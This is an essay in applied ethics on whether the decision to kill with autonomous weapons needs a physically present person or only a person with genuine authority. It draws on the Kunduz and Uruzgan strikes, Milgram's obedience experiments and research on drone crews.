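# Physical presence and genuine authority in decisions to kill with autonomous weapons

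## The two positions and the decision they dispute

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, and they now also use software that finds and ranks targets for people to attack. Soldiers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how these technologies affect the decision to kill, including whether someone must be physically near the person about to die for the decision to be a proper one.

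The presence position holds that somebody must be physically present when the decision to kill with an autonomous weapon is made, close enough to the target to perceive the scene directly and to be in danger there. On this view, a person at the front is the last one who can make a moral judgement about a machine-assisted killing, which means deciding whether this killing is justified here and now, not only whether a rule permits it. The authority position holds that a person's location does not matter if they have genuine authority: the information, time, competence and power to approve, refuse or stop the strike, and the duty to answer for it.

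Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about whether a human decides, and much less about where that human is. British defence officials are considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). In Washington, three members of the House of Representatives introduced the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled force, according to *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, a Small Wars Journal article by the retired US Army general Eric Wesley and the technology executive Aaron Poynton. They point out that this wording leaves room for judgement at different points in the chain of command. The human could be a soldier in the street or an officer on another continent.

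### The steps of a strike

Militaries divide an attack into a sequence of functions that soldiers call the kill chain. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (Deptula, 2024) lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Five steps are enough to address the question of who judges.

The first step is to find a possible target. A camera, radar, phone intercept or patrol detects something, and someone fixes its position and follows it. The next step is to identify it, for example as a fighter or a farmer. A person with the authority to approve the attack then decides whether it may go ahead. The law of armed conflict obliges that person to check that the target is military (distinction), that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and that the attackers have taken precautions. During the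 attack, someone may still be able to steer the weapon away. Afterwards, someone assesses what it hit and whether to strike again.

The person who approves may be a general in another country, a pilot overhead, or a forward controller. A forward controller is a soldier near the fighting who directs aircraft onto targets and clears them to release weapons (in US usage, a joint terminal attack controller, or JTAC).

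A moral checkpoint is any point in this sequence where a person can judge the strike and prevent it. One strike can have several: an analyst who doubts the identification can hold the target back, a commander can refuse to approve the strike, and a forward controller can wave off an aircraft that is already on its run. Assessment comes too late to stop the first bomb, but it can lead someone to call off a second.

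### Where software acts

The software used at the finding and identifying steps is usually a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. Newer ones learn patterns from data. The paper distinguishes two uses that are often confused, intelligence processing and target nomination. Intelligence processing merges satellite images, radar returns, intercepted messages and other data into a picture that an analyst can use. Target nomination proposes particular things or people to attack. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which runs Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted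 Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*.

Autonomous weapons take over the attacking step as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives four examples of weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot: the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot air defence batteries, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target and dive on it. Most of these are defensive. Heller (2023) lists offensive uses in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh of weapons that have a fully autonomous mode.

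The important word in the definition is "select". Deptula counts the Javelin anti-tank missile among existing uses of autonomy because it guides itself after launch, but the gunner has already selected the tank. Some drones are harder to classify because they can switch from remote control to autonomy during a flight. Wood and colleagues use the term last-mile targeting for software that takes over when a weapon has only limited autonomy or loses its connection to the operator. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

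A second set of terms describes the human's role, and The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* sets out the usual three. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks without approval while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises. The US Defense Department directive that Deptula quotes counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so "autonomous" covers both on and out of the loop. Other governments define the term differently. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, urged the British government to bring its definition closer to those of the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

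The loop terms describe who is allowed to intervene, not whether that person could do so in time or knows enough to want to. A decision-support system always formally has a human in the loop, since a person makes the attack, but the system's ranking determines which candidates that person looks at. If the list is long and time is short, the person may have only nominal authority, which is a formal right to approve or refuse a strike without the conditions needed to use it.

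### The argument from presence

The idea that the forward human is the last moral checkpoint resembles a conclusion in Major Raymond Anderson's 2026 thesis on how JTACs can survive modern air defences and drones. He warns that automatic target recognition speeds up the kill chain but also produces false positives, performs poorly in cities and can be deceived. According to the summary in Air University's *Ethical, Legal and Operational Challenges of AI-Driven Warfare and Autonomous Systems*, he concludes that JTACs must remain the "final human safeguard" for proportionality, collateral damage estimates and target validation. His claim is about a specific military job, but there is also a more general argument, which follows.

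1. A killing in war requires a moral judgement about that killing.
2. Machines cannot make moral judgements.
3. Only a physically present person can make the judgement properly, because such a person (a) perceives more of the scene, (b) is more restrained, (c) can refuse, and (d) encounters the person killed.
4. In a machine-assisted strike, the person at the front is the last human being who can act before the weapon hits.
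5. Therefore a strike with nobody present goes ahead without a proper moral judgement, and an army that withdraws the forward person removes the last moral checkpoint.

Premise 1 has support well beyond the presence camp. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, warns against treating legal compliance as a substitute for judgement. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky oppose autonomous weapons even assuming they would follow the rules of combat better than people do. If they are right, the decision to kill involves something that even perfect compliance with the rules would not supply.

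Ramos (2026) gives the plainest recent statement of premise 2 in *We Shot the Wrong People*: "AI computes; it does not judge." Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns, whereas a soldier infers intent from context and behaviour. Deptula disagrees, at least in part. He thinks people can write targeting algorithms that deal with ethical issues at the speed of combat and in accordance with humanitarian law, without the fatigue and stress that distort human choices. But he is describing reliable compliance, which premise 1 distinguishes from moral judgement. His answer therefore defeats premise 2 only for someone who thinks that moral judgement is nothing more than applying good rules well.

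The presence position depends on premise 3, which needs more support than the first two premises provide. Ramos, for example, grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but objects to letting the machine decide in close ground combat. An officer with a video link and a veto would meet that objection as well as a soldier in the street would. To get from "a human must judge" to "a human must be there", one has to show that distance impairs the judgement. Reasons (a) to (c) are claims about what people at different distances see, feel and can do, so evidence can count for or against them. Reason (d) is different, because someone could hold that a killer owes the victim a human encounter even if people at the scene turned out to make more mistakes.

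Premise 4 makes the checkpoint the last one, which gives the argument much of its appeal. A defender of the premise can accept that analysts, lawyers and commanders are checkpoints too, because they judge earlier, on the facts as they then stood. A family may come out of a doorway after the lawyer has signed, and the person on the spot can still react. The premise is not true of every strike, since a distant operator may also be able to divert a weapon in flight. The word "front" is also too loose, because a forward controller who follows the target only on a tablet, from behind a hill, is near the fighting but not present in the sense that premise 3 requires.

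### The rebuttal

The authority position answers with an argument of its own.

1. Presence is not necessary. A distant person with the information, time, competence and power to do so can judge a killing and prevent it.
2. Presence is not sufficient. A person at the scene who has no power over the strike can judge it and still be unable to prevent it.
3. Whatever presence contributes, such as a better view or a stronger reluctance, changes what happens only if it reaches someone with authority.
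4. Therefore a strike needs genuine authority somewhere in the sequence, and presence matters only as far as it helps the person who holds that authority.

Someone far away can certainly refuse a single strike and have the refusal take effect. Deptula, who led air operations in Afghanistan, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war, American aircraft could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country until the four-star general in charge of US Central Command had approved it. Once, he said, the restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Deptula tells the story as a complaint, and wonders how many people died because of the missed strike. Premise 1 of the rebuttal also requires that the person deciding know enough about each target to judge well, and the story doesn't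 show whether the general did.

A defender of presence should attack premise 3, which assumes that the point of judging a killing is to affect whether it happens. Anyone who accepts reason (d) will deny this, because on that view the encounter matters even when it does not change the strike.

Some writers on the authority side go further and argue that people can exercise authority in advance. Wesley and Poynton imagine a commander who releases an autonomous system for one hour against enemy armoured vehicles, within geographic boundaries, with confidence thresholds and abort procedures. They argue that human judgement has already shaped this mission, and that a second person's click in the final second may add little but ritual. Devitt's *Advance Control Directives* (2023) models the idea on the directives patients use to settle their medical care before they lose the capacity to choose.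 An opinion column in The Blaze, *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, finds a precedent in the standing orders of air defence, where the commander exercises judgement by choosing a weapons status. Under "weapons hold" a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

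This extension does not follow from the four steps of the rebuttal. A commander who approves a class of targets at noon has judged a kind of killing, but premise 1 of the presence argument puts in doubt whether that amounts to judging the particular killing at ten to one. Advocates of advance authority also limit it in crowded places. Wesley and Poynton want the strongest requirements for direct human review where systems operate in populated areas or select human targets, and the column in The Blaze puts a dense city under "weapons hold", with a person authorising each engagement. They and the presence camp therefore agree that a person must approve each strike on a city street, but can differ over where that person has to be.

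### A figure in a street

Suppose that a drone is circling over a town where two armies are fighting. Its software flags a person in the street carrying a tube on one shoulder, labels the tube a probable rocket launcher and recommends a strike. A second, armed drone is in range. The tube could be a launcher or a drainpipe being carried home for a repair. The four versions of this case differ only in where the person overseeing the strike decision is and what that person can do.

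In the first version a forward controller stands in a doorway sixty metres away. She sees the figure directly, and if the tube is a launcher she may be its target. She has the training and a minute or two to decide, and the armed drone will not fire without her word. In the second she stands in the same doorway and sees the same things, but the strike will go ahead in ten seconds unless headquarters receives an objection, and her radio message takes longer than that to get through. In the third she is at a command post two hundred kilometres away. She has live video from several angles, a line to troops in the town, and the same minute or two, and the drone again will not fire without her word. In the fourth she is at the command post with one narrow video picture, a button marked "reject" and ten seconds, too little time to examine the picture. She has only nominal authority in the second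 and fourth versions.

| Version | Presence position | Authority position |
|---|---|---|
| Present, with authority | A moral checkpoint | A moral checkpoint |
| Present, without authority | No checkpoint, if reason (c) counts; on a looser reading, still a partial one | No checkpoint |
| Remote, with authority | No checkpoint, or a defective one | A moral checkpoint |
| Remote, without authority | No checkpoint | No checkpoint |

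Agreeing on the first version means agreeing that someone can judge and prevent the strike, but that person may still judge wrongly. In 2009, Ramos was present and in command when he authorised fire that wounded two of his own side. On the fourth version, both camps can endorse the complaint in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

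The second version tests how carefully someone holds the presence position. Under premise 3, presence is valuable partly because it includes the ability to refuse, which the controller in the doorway has lost. A consistent defender must therefore say that presence is necessary but not sufficient, and that this strike has no checkpoint either. Those who speak more loosely of "keeping a soldier forward" may feel that presence still matters here because somebody sees what happens. That may well be worth having, since a witness can report the killing afterwards, but it does not help the man with the drainpipe.

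The two positions disagree about the third version, and the disagreement can be over a fact or a principle. A defender of presence may say that the version is unrealistic, because nobody at a command post would have enough information about such a street. Reed, who has spent time among drone pilots in Ukraine, lends this some support in *What Comes After Geneva?* by describing how hard it is, through a narrow drone feed and under time pressure, to tell a medic from an armed soldier carrying a stretcher. If that difficulty is general, the remote controller lacks genuine authority, and the case becomes the fourth version. The authority camp could accept this without giving up any premise, and conclude that, with present equipment, the person with authority over such a street should be in it.

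The disagreement over principle begins once the remote controller has the information. The case gives her the power to refuse. It is unclear how distance affects her restraint, since it might make her careless or spare her the fear that makes people shoot too soon. She certainly lacks only the encounter, so a defender of presence who still objects to the strike is objecting to something a better camera could not fix.

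## What a person at the scene can perceive

Reason (a) in the argument from presence was that someone in the street perceives more of it than someone watching a screen. An attacker can recognise a tank from its shape, but a man's shape does not show whether he is about to shoot, wants to surrender, is hiding in fear or is doing a household chore. The attacker has to infer that from what the man does, what the people around him do, and what usually happens in that place at that hour.

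### Reading intent from context

Ramos gives the example of a child crouched by the roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A still photograph might look the same in all four cases. An observer at the scene could learn more by noticing whether other children are playing nearby, whether the adults have left the street, and whether the child keeps glancing at the soldiers.

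Whether an attack is right can also change after someone has chosen the target, as Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in remarks that appear in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*. A combatant can surrender or be wounded and so gain protection from attack, and civilians can enter the area where a weapon is operating. It is fairly easy to see that a fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands is surrendering, but much harder to see that one with a rifle still across his chest is too badly hurt to fight.

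In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses the ability to judge such cases well, which he calls phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom. It concerns particulars as well as general rules, because people always act in particular circumstances, and nobody can list in advance every circumstance that ought to count. For example, a rule that permits soldiers to shoot anyone who carries a rifle towards their position needs exceptions for medics, who, as Reed notes, may carry light weapons to defend themselves and the wounded, for a shepherd who keeps a gun against wolves, and for a man coming to hand his weapon in. Whoever drafts the rule can add all of these and still miss another. A person with practical wisdom notices when following the rule would be wrong, even if nobody wrote down the exception.

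*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), an essay on what Aristotle can teach about military AI, adapts the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people tied to the track to one person on another. In the adapted version, the person designs a model that chooses the track. The essay uses this version to ask whether the designer is still responsible for the death, but the change also affects what the person can perceive. Someone at the lever might notice that the five have worked themselves loose, while the designer can't because they have to decide before anyone is on the track.

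This is a good argument against leaving the decision to a list of rules, but a weaker one against software that learns from examples, because such software might pick up regularities that experienced soldiers rely on but cannot put into words. The objection to such software has to rest on the risk that it will fail in unfamiliar cases, or that enemies will find out what it recognises and disguise themselves accordingly. Ramos makes roughly this objection when he describes ground combat as chaotic and full of deception.

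Aristotle supports the presence position less than he first appears to. He thinks practical wisdom comes from experience, which is why he says that young people can be good at geometry without having it. Many soldiers at the front are about twenty, and an older officer at a command post may well have more practical wisdom. Aristotle also says that practical wisdom depends on a kind of perception, but he means recognising what matters in a situation, not seeing or hearing. Someone watching a video could do that, and being at the scene doesn't guarantee it.

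### Ramos on the ridge

Ramos was at the scene himself, with experienced soldiers. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The Rangers had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet and taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet.

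He concludes that people should keep the decision and that machines should help them make it. He thinks software that merged the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He opposes "the growing desire to remove the human from the lethal decisions altogether". His position requires a human to make the decision, but it does not require that person to be at the scene. His examples are stronger evidence that machines cannot judge than that distant people cannot, though they may leave the impression that he is defending presence because they come from close combat.

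The same is true of his claim that AI computes and does not judge. *The Boundary We Were Warned About*, by the newsletter writer twvme, traces this distinction to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966. A decade later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that a computer can optimise within the constraints people give it but cannot decide whether those constraints are morally legitimate. If he was right, a person has to judge, but that leaves open where the person should be.

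The mistake on the ridge also shows how several people at a scene can agree and be wrong. Suppose each of three sources would mistake friendly troops for the enemy one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. But if the intercepts lead everyone to expect the enemy on that slope, the snipers and gunners may see what they expect to see, and the chance of a joint error rises towards one in ten. Being close to the scene doesn't prevent this, because people in the same platoon hear the same radio traffic and have the same reasons to be afraid.

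Ramos also based his decision largely on other people's reports, even though he was there. He probably most needed to know where the other Rangers were. That is hard to see from a smoky mountainside, but a map that tracked every friendly unit would show it.

### What a forward controller sees

The forward controller's job is the closest in modern armies to the role the presence position describes. The controller tells a pilot where the target is, where friendly troops are and how to approach, usually in a standard nine-line radio message. The controller then checks that the pilot is looking at the right target before clearing the attack.

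US doctrine for close air support does not always require the forward controller to see the target. It sets out three types of control. Under Type 1, the controller must see both the aircraft and the target for each attack. Under Type 2, the controller still clears each attack but may be unable to see the aircraft, the target or both, and can work from another observer's report or a video feed. Under Type 3, the controller clears an aircraft for several attacks within stated limits.

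Controllers who can see the target have other demands on their attention. Soldiers who direct artillery do similar work. According to the Pennsylvania National Guard, they huddle over their instruments to locate the target, describe it, and radio a precise request to a fire direction centre, sometimes while defending themselves. In July 2025 the Guard demonstrated Project Shrike, a system meant to simplify this work.

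Eric Sanderson, an Air Force officer, and Aaron Hinton, a data scientist, explain in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) how drones now let controllers move back. The US Air Force has bought its controller teams C100 quadcopters, which fit in a rucksack and can carry a laser that marks a target for a guided bomb. Laser guidance works when the enemy is jamming GPS, but the beam needs an uninterrupted line of sight to the target. With the drone, a controller can stay hidden and keep the beam on a target far beyond the front line. But the controller then sees the target only through a camera, as someone in another country would.

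Sanderson and Hinton also propose an "Artificial RTO", named after the radio telephone operator who handles a commander's communications. It would transcribe the controller's radio traffic and read friendly positions from a digital map. A small language model on a phone-sized device would pick out the important details and pass calculations to conventional software, because language models make things up. The assistant would also look up current airspace orders and weapon safety rules in a database that the unit could update.

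In their imagined example, a controller asks for a 500-pound bomb. The assistant finds a protected civilian building 250 metres from the aim point, warns that the bomb's effects would reach it, and suggests a 250-pound bomb instead. The controller accepts the suggestion and still makes the final decision on release. The warning would be valuable, but it depends on somebody having already put the building on a no-strike list. The assistant would not warn about a family that had taken shelter in an unlisted building next door.

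According to the paper, a later version could run on the drone, find and track targets, and draft the whole attack brief for the controller to validate. The controller would then learn about the scene mainly from the software that proposed the attack, which increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital that Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in the Afghan city of Kunduz. MSF counted 42 dead. General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command released a redacted version of the report in April 2016. The report reconstructs what each person involved in the strike could see.

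Afghan special forces planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service building that they believed insurgents were occupying, and asked their American partners for air support. The American ground commander was at the provincial police compound, out of sight of both that building and the hospital, and relied on what the Afghans told him. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and an equipment failure stopped the crew from transmitting video. The crew moved to a more distant orbit when they thought a missile had targeted them. From there, their targeting system placed the Afghans' coordinates in an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had received by radio and settled on the hospital, a few hundred metres from the intended target.

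They had several chances to discover the error. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates. They saw no hostile activity at the hospital. The ground commander approved the strike and his forward controller passed the clearance to the crew, but neither realised that the crew were looking at a different building. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The hospital was on the no-strike list held there, but nobody at headquarters noticed the match. The firing began at 2:08 in the morning. At 2:20 MSF telephoned an officer at Bagram to say that the hospital was under attack. Headquarters and the ground commander did not grasp what had happened until 2:37, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

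| Who | What they could perceive or knew | Power over the strike |
|---|---|---|
| MSF staff | That the building was a working hospital | None, apart from telephoning |
| Afghan special forces | Which building they wanted to clear | Could request a strike |
| Ground commander and forward controller | Neither building, only reports of them | Could approve, refuse or stop it |
| Gunship crew | The hospital, from the air at night | Could hold fire |
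| Headquarters at Bagram | The coordinates and the no-strike list | Could order a halt |

A controller with a view of the intended building would have had a good chance of noticing that the shells were landing elsewhere, which counts in favour of presence. But an officer at Bagram could have prevented the strike before it began by comparing two sets of coordinates, without seeing the scene. The people who knew the building best were inside it and had no power over the aircraft, so they were in an even worse position than the controller in the doorway whose objection arrives too late.

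Danger impaired the view as well. The crew moved to the distant orbit because they feared a missile, which led to the confusion over the coordinates. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* describes the reverse, where uncrewed aircraft fly ahead and draw the enemy's fire. A pilot who is not dodging missiles has time to compare sensor readings, check for civilians and call off the attack. Physical presence includes being in danger, and that distraction may undo some of what people gain in perception by being closer.

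### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, American special forces were operating with Afghan troops near a village in Uruzgan province. For several hours, a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles that they suspected of carrying fighters towards the troops, while analysts in Florida watched the same video. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles with the ground commander's approval. The passengers were civilians, including women and children, and by the US military's count the strike killed as many as 23 of them.

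Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the ground commander had not understood who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He partly blamed "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting by the Predator crew. The analysts had reported children, but the crew were sceptical. In the exchanges that followed, the children were described as adolescents, and the ground commander came to believe that the vehicles held about twenty men of fighting age. According to a transcript that the *Los Angeles Times* obtained, the crew even took the passengers' stopping to pray as a sign that they were insurgents.

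The camera had shown the children. A sharper picture might have made them harder to explain away, but the larger failures were in how the crew interpreted the video and what they passed on. This makes Uruzgan weaker evidence against remote cameras than it may seem. Ramos's snipers, who had excellent scopes and no satellite link, also reported the enemy that everyone expected.

Distance still mattered. Someone who had lived in the district would not have treated prayer as suspicious, and soldiers at a roadblock could have stopped the vehicles and looked inside. The ground commander was in the same province but kilometres from the convoy, and he could neither recognise the prayer as ordinary nor search the vehicles.

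### Human error and the comparison with machines

The widely repeated claim that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war cannot be right as worded. The United Nations attributed most of those casualties to the Taliban and other insurgents, who often used roadside bombs and suicide attacks. The figure probably comes from the analyst Larry Lewis's studies of US military records, and it makes more sense as a share of the harm that American and allied forces caused. Even then, it does not measure how often soldiers identified people correctly, or separate mistakes made at the scene from those made while watching a screen. It also depends on how well the military investigated its own mistakes.

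Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* makes the most sustained case that human error undermines claims of human superiority. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, is not overcome by fear or anger, and reliably does what he decides to do. Psychological research shows that biases, emotions and physical limits distort real people's decisions, especially when they are in danger and unsure of what is happening. Heller also thinks the law of armed conflict demands less understanding of people's intentions than critics suppose. Since sensors and AI are improving quickly, he concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

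His point about danger and uncertainty is a serious problem for the presence position, because the person at the front faces the most of both. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* makes the related claim that a human override late in an engagement is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's mistakes, because the person has little time and incomplete information. If so, the last person able to stop a strike may also be one of the people least able to judge whether to stop it.

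But Heller's conclusion does not follow from the unreliability of soldiers. The claim that machines will improve enough to overtake them is a forecast, and in a published reply Bo disputes the whole "Humans vs. AWS" comparison of targeting accuracy. A fair test would give people and software the same scenes, in which the testers know who is a civilian and who is a fighter, and count both the civilians attacked and the fighters missed. It would include scenes unlike anything in the software's training data. It would also test people working with software, the arrangement Ramos wants, which a contest between humans and machines leaves out.

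Legal compliance also differs from moral judgement. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on executions, who held that a human being should "decide afresh" in each case whether to use force. Heller answers that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything, since people have already decided which kinds of targets it will attack. That may be so, but they decided before the scene existed and, like the designer in the revised trolley problem, could not have noticed that a particular man was trying to surrender.

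### What depends on being there

Equipment can supply much of the information that people credit to presence, often better than the eye can. A drone can see in the dark, look behind a wall and watch a street for hours. Tracking systems can show where friendly troops are, and a database can show that a building is a hospital if someone has entered it and someone checks. The cases of Kunduz and Ramos's ridge suggest that these mundane facts are often the ones that matter.

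Local knowledge depends less on being at the scene. It comes from familiarity with a place over time, and physical presence at the moment of the strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A soldier who has patrolled a street for months may know that boys carry pipes home from a workshop every evening. A soldier who arrived an hour ago does not know this, but a distant analyst who has watched the street since spring might. An interpreter from the town could supply some of this knowledge by telephone.

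Some facts are hidden from observers at any distance. Reed once re-entered Ukraine as a civilian, carrying a drone he intended to fly, in a vehicle normally used for humanitarian work. Video of a strike on that vehicle would have looked like an attack on an aid mission. Someone standing beside the road would have seen the same innocent-looking vehicle, and would have had to stop it, search it and question Reed to learn more.

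The strongest perceptual advantage of being at the scene is that a person there can call out, order someone to halt, or question a neighbour. A drone operator who can only watch has to wait for people to reveal what they are doing. A remote operator with a loudspeaker or a ground robot could do some of what a person at the scene can do, so even this advantage depends partly on current equipment.

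The controller in the doorway could shout to the man with the tube to put it down. If he does, and she sees that it is a drainpipe, she has learned something that no camera angle had shown her. But he may not understand her, or he may run, as frightened people do whether or not they are fighters. To learn anything from his response, she also has to wait for it while sixty metres from what may be a rocket launcher.

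## Closeness, restraint and the power to refuse

The argument from presence makes two more claims that evidence can test. Reason (b) is that closeness makes people less willing to kill. Reason (c) is that a person at the scene can refuse a wrong order. These claims are easy to confuse because a reluctant soldier is more likely to refuse, but either can be true without the other. Someone may be reluctant to kill but have no way to prevent the death, and someone without that reluctance may still be able to cancel the strike.

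### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence on closeness comes from Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist who tested in 1961 and 1962 how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when told to. Each participant played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer and raise the voltage each time. The learner was working with Milgram, and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue. Milgram counted how many participants reached the maximum of 450 volts.

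Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, most of them with 40 people. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) collected the results in *Meta-Milgram*, and eight of the versions are relevant to distance and authority.

| What Milgram varied | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, audible cries | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
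| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage, without orders | 1 of 40 (3%) |

The first four rows support reason (b). Obedience fell by more than half as the learner moved from the next room to within arm's reach. Even so, almost a third of the teachers continued to the maximum shock while holding the learner's hand down.

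The telephone version tests how the authority's closeness affects obedience. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, says the researcher gave orders by phone, while Haslam and colleagues describe an experimenter who told the teacher to carry on alone, gave a number to call, and left. Either way, taking the experimenter out of the room reduced obedience about as much as making the teacher touch the learner.

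Milgram ran these versions at different times, so other differences between them could have affected the results. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb therefore varied the distance of both the learner and the experimenter in a single experiment, which Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at the tenth command, for a shock marked 150 volts. When the learner was in the room, 57 of 80 people obeyed every command, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. When the experimenter was in the room, 69 of 80 obeyed every command, compared with 59 of 80 when he was not. Both effects were in the same direction as Milgram's but smaller, perhaps because the experiment stopped before many people reached the voltage at which they would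 have refused.

Obedience was highest when the experimenter was in the room and the learner was behind a wall. An operator at a command post is in roughly the same position, with superiors nearby and the target far away, while the controller in the doorway is near the target and far from her commander. This result is the best experimental support for the presence position, but half of that support depends on the controller's distance from her commander. She loses some of that advantage if the commander watches through a drone and talks to her over a headset, and a remote operator would gain some of it by working out of the commander's sight.

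The last two rows of the table give the authority position more support. When teachers could choose the voltage themselves, one in forty went to the maximum, although the learner was still in another room. The low figure is not surprising, since nobody had asked them to go that high, but it shows that distance alone did not make people cruel. When someone else pressed the switch and the teacher only read out the questions, nearly everyone continued to the end. A soldier who marks a target for someone else's weapon is in a similar position, even at close range.

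How far any of this applies to war is uncertain. Milgram's learner was a volunteer who could not hurt the teacher, whereas the man with the tube may be about to fire a rocket. Haslam and colleagues also note that archival research has found troubling differences between the procedure Milgram described and the one he carried out.

### Grossman, Marshall and the men who did not fire

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, argues in *On Killing* (1995) that most people strongly resist killing others, and that this resistance weakens with distance. In his account, killing is hardest with a bayonet, easier with a rifle and easier still with a bomb. The former soldier Raghu Raman extends the scale in the Hindustan Times article *In the age of AI, a kill that requires no killer*. He places the drone operator, who kills through a screen and drives home for dinner,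 beyond the bomber, and the autonomous weapon at the far end because it needs no human to do the killing.

Raman credits Grossman with documenting that 75 to 80% of soldiers in the Second World War could not bring themselves to fire at the enemy. The figure goes back to S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen used their weapons in a typical engagement. He said he learned this by interviewing companies soon after they fought.

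In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller argued that Marshall had probably never gathered the data. Spiller found no trace of such statistics in the surviving notebooks, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war and found that the officers were more concerned about soldiers firing too much than too little. Grossman defends the general conclusion with other evidence, such as how rarely nineteenth-century infantry hit one another at short range.

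Even if Marshall was right, his figure could show at most that many men under fire do not shoot. A soldier who is willing to kill may still hold his fire because he can't see a target, because he is pinned down, or because a muzzle flash would give away his position. Marshall also did not compare soldiers near the enemy with soldiers far away, so his figure does not give Grossman's scale of distances the support people usually claim for it.

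Raman's other example is the Christmas truce of 1914, when men in trenches fifty yards apart sang, came out and shared cigarettes. The trenches had been just as close the week before, when the same men were trying to kill each other. Meeting face to face seems to have mattered more than the distance between the trenches.

### Drone crews

Grossman's scale combines how far the killer is from the victim with how little of the victim he sees, which used to go together. A bomber pilot a few miles up sees a grid of roofs, but a drone crew on another continent may watch a man for days, see him with his children, fire, and then keep the camera on the site to count the bodies.

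Health studies suggest that physical distance does not make killing easy for many drone crew members. In 2013 the military epidemiologists Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of about 700 US Air Force drone pilots with those of more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for age, experience and other differences, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. In a study published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators, and about 4% reported enough symptoms to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. That is lower than the usual estimates for troops returning from ground combat, but the drone operators had been in no physical danger.

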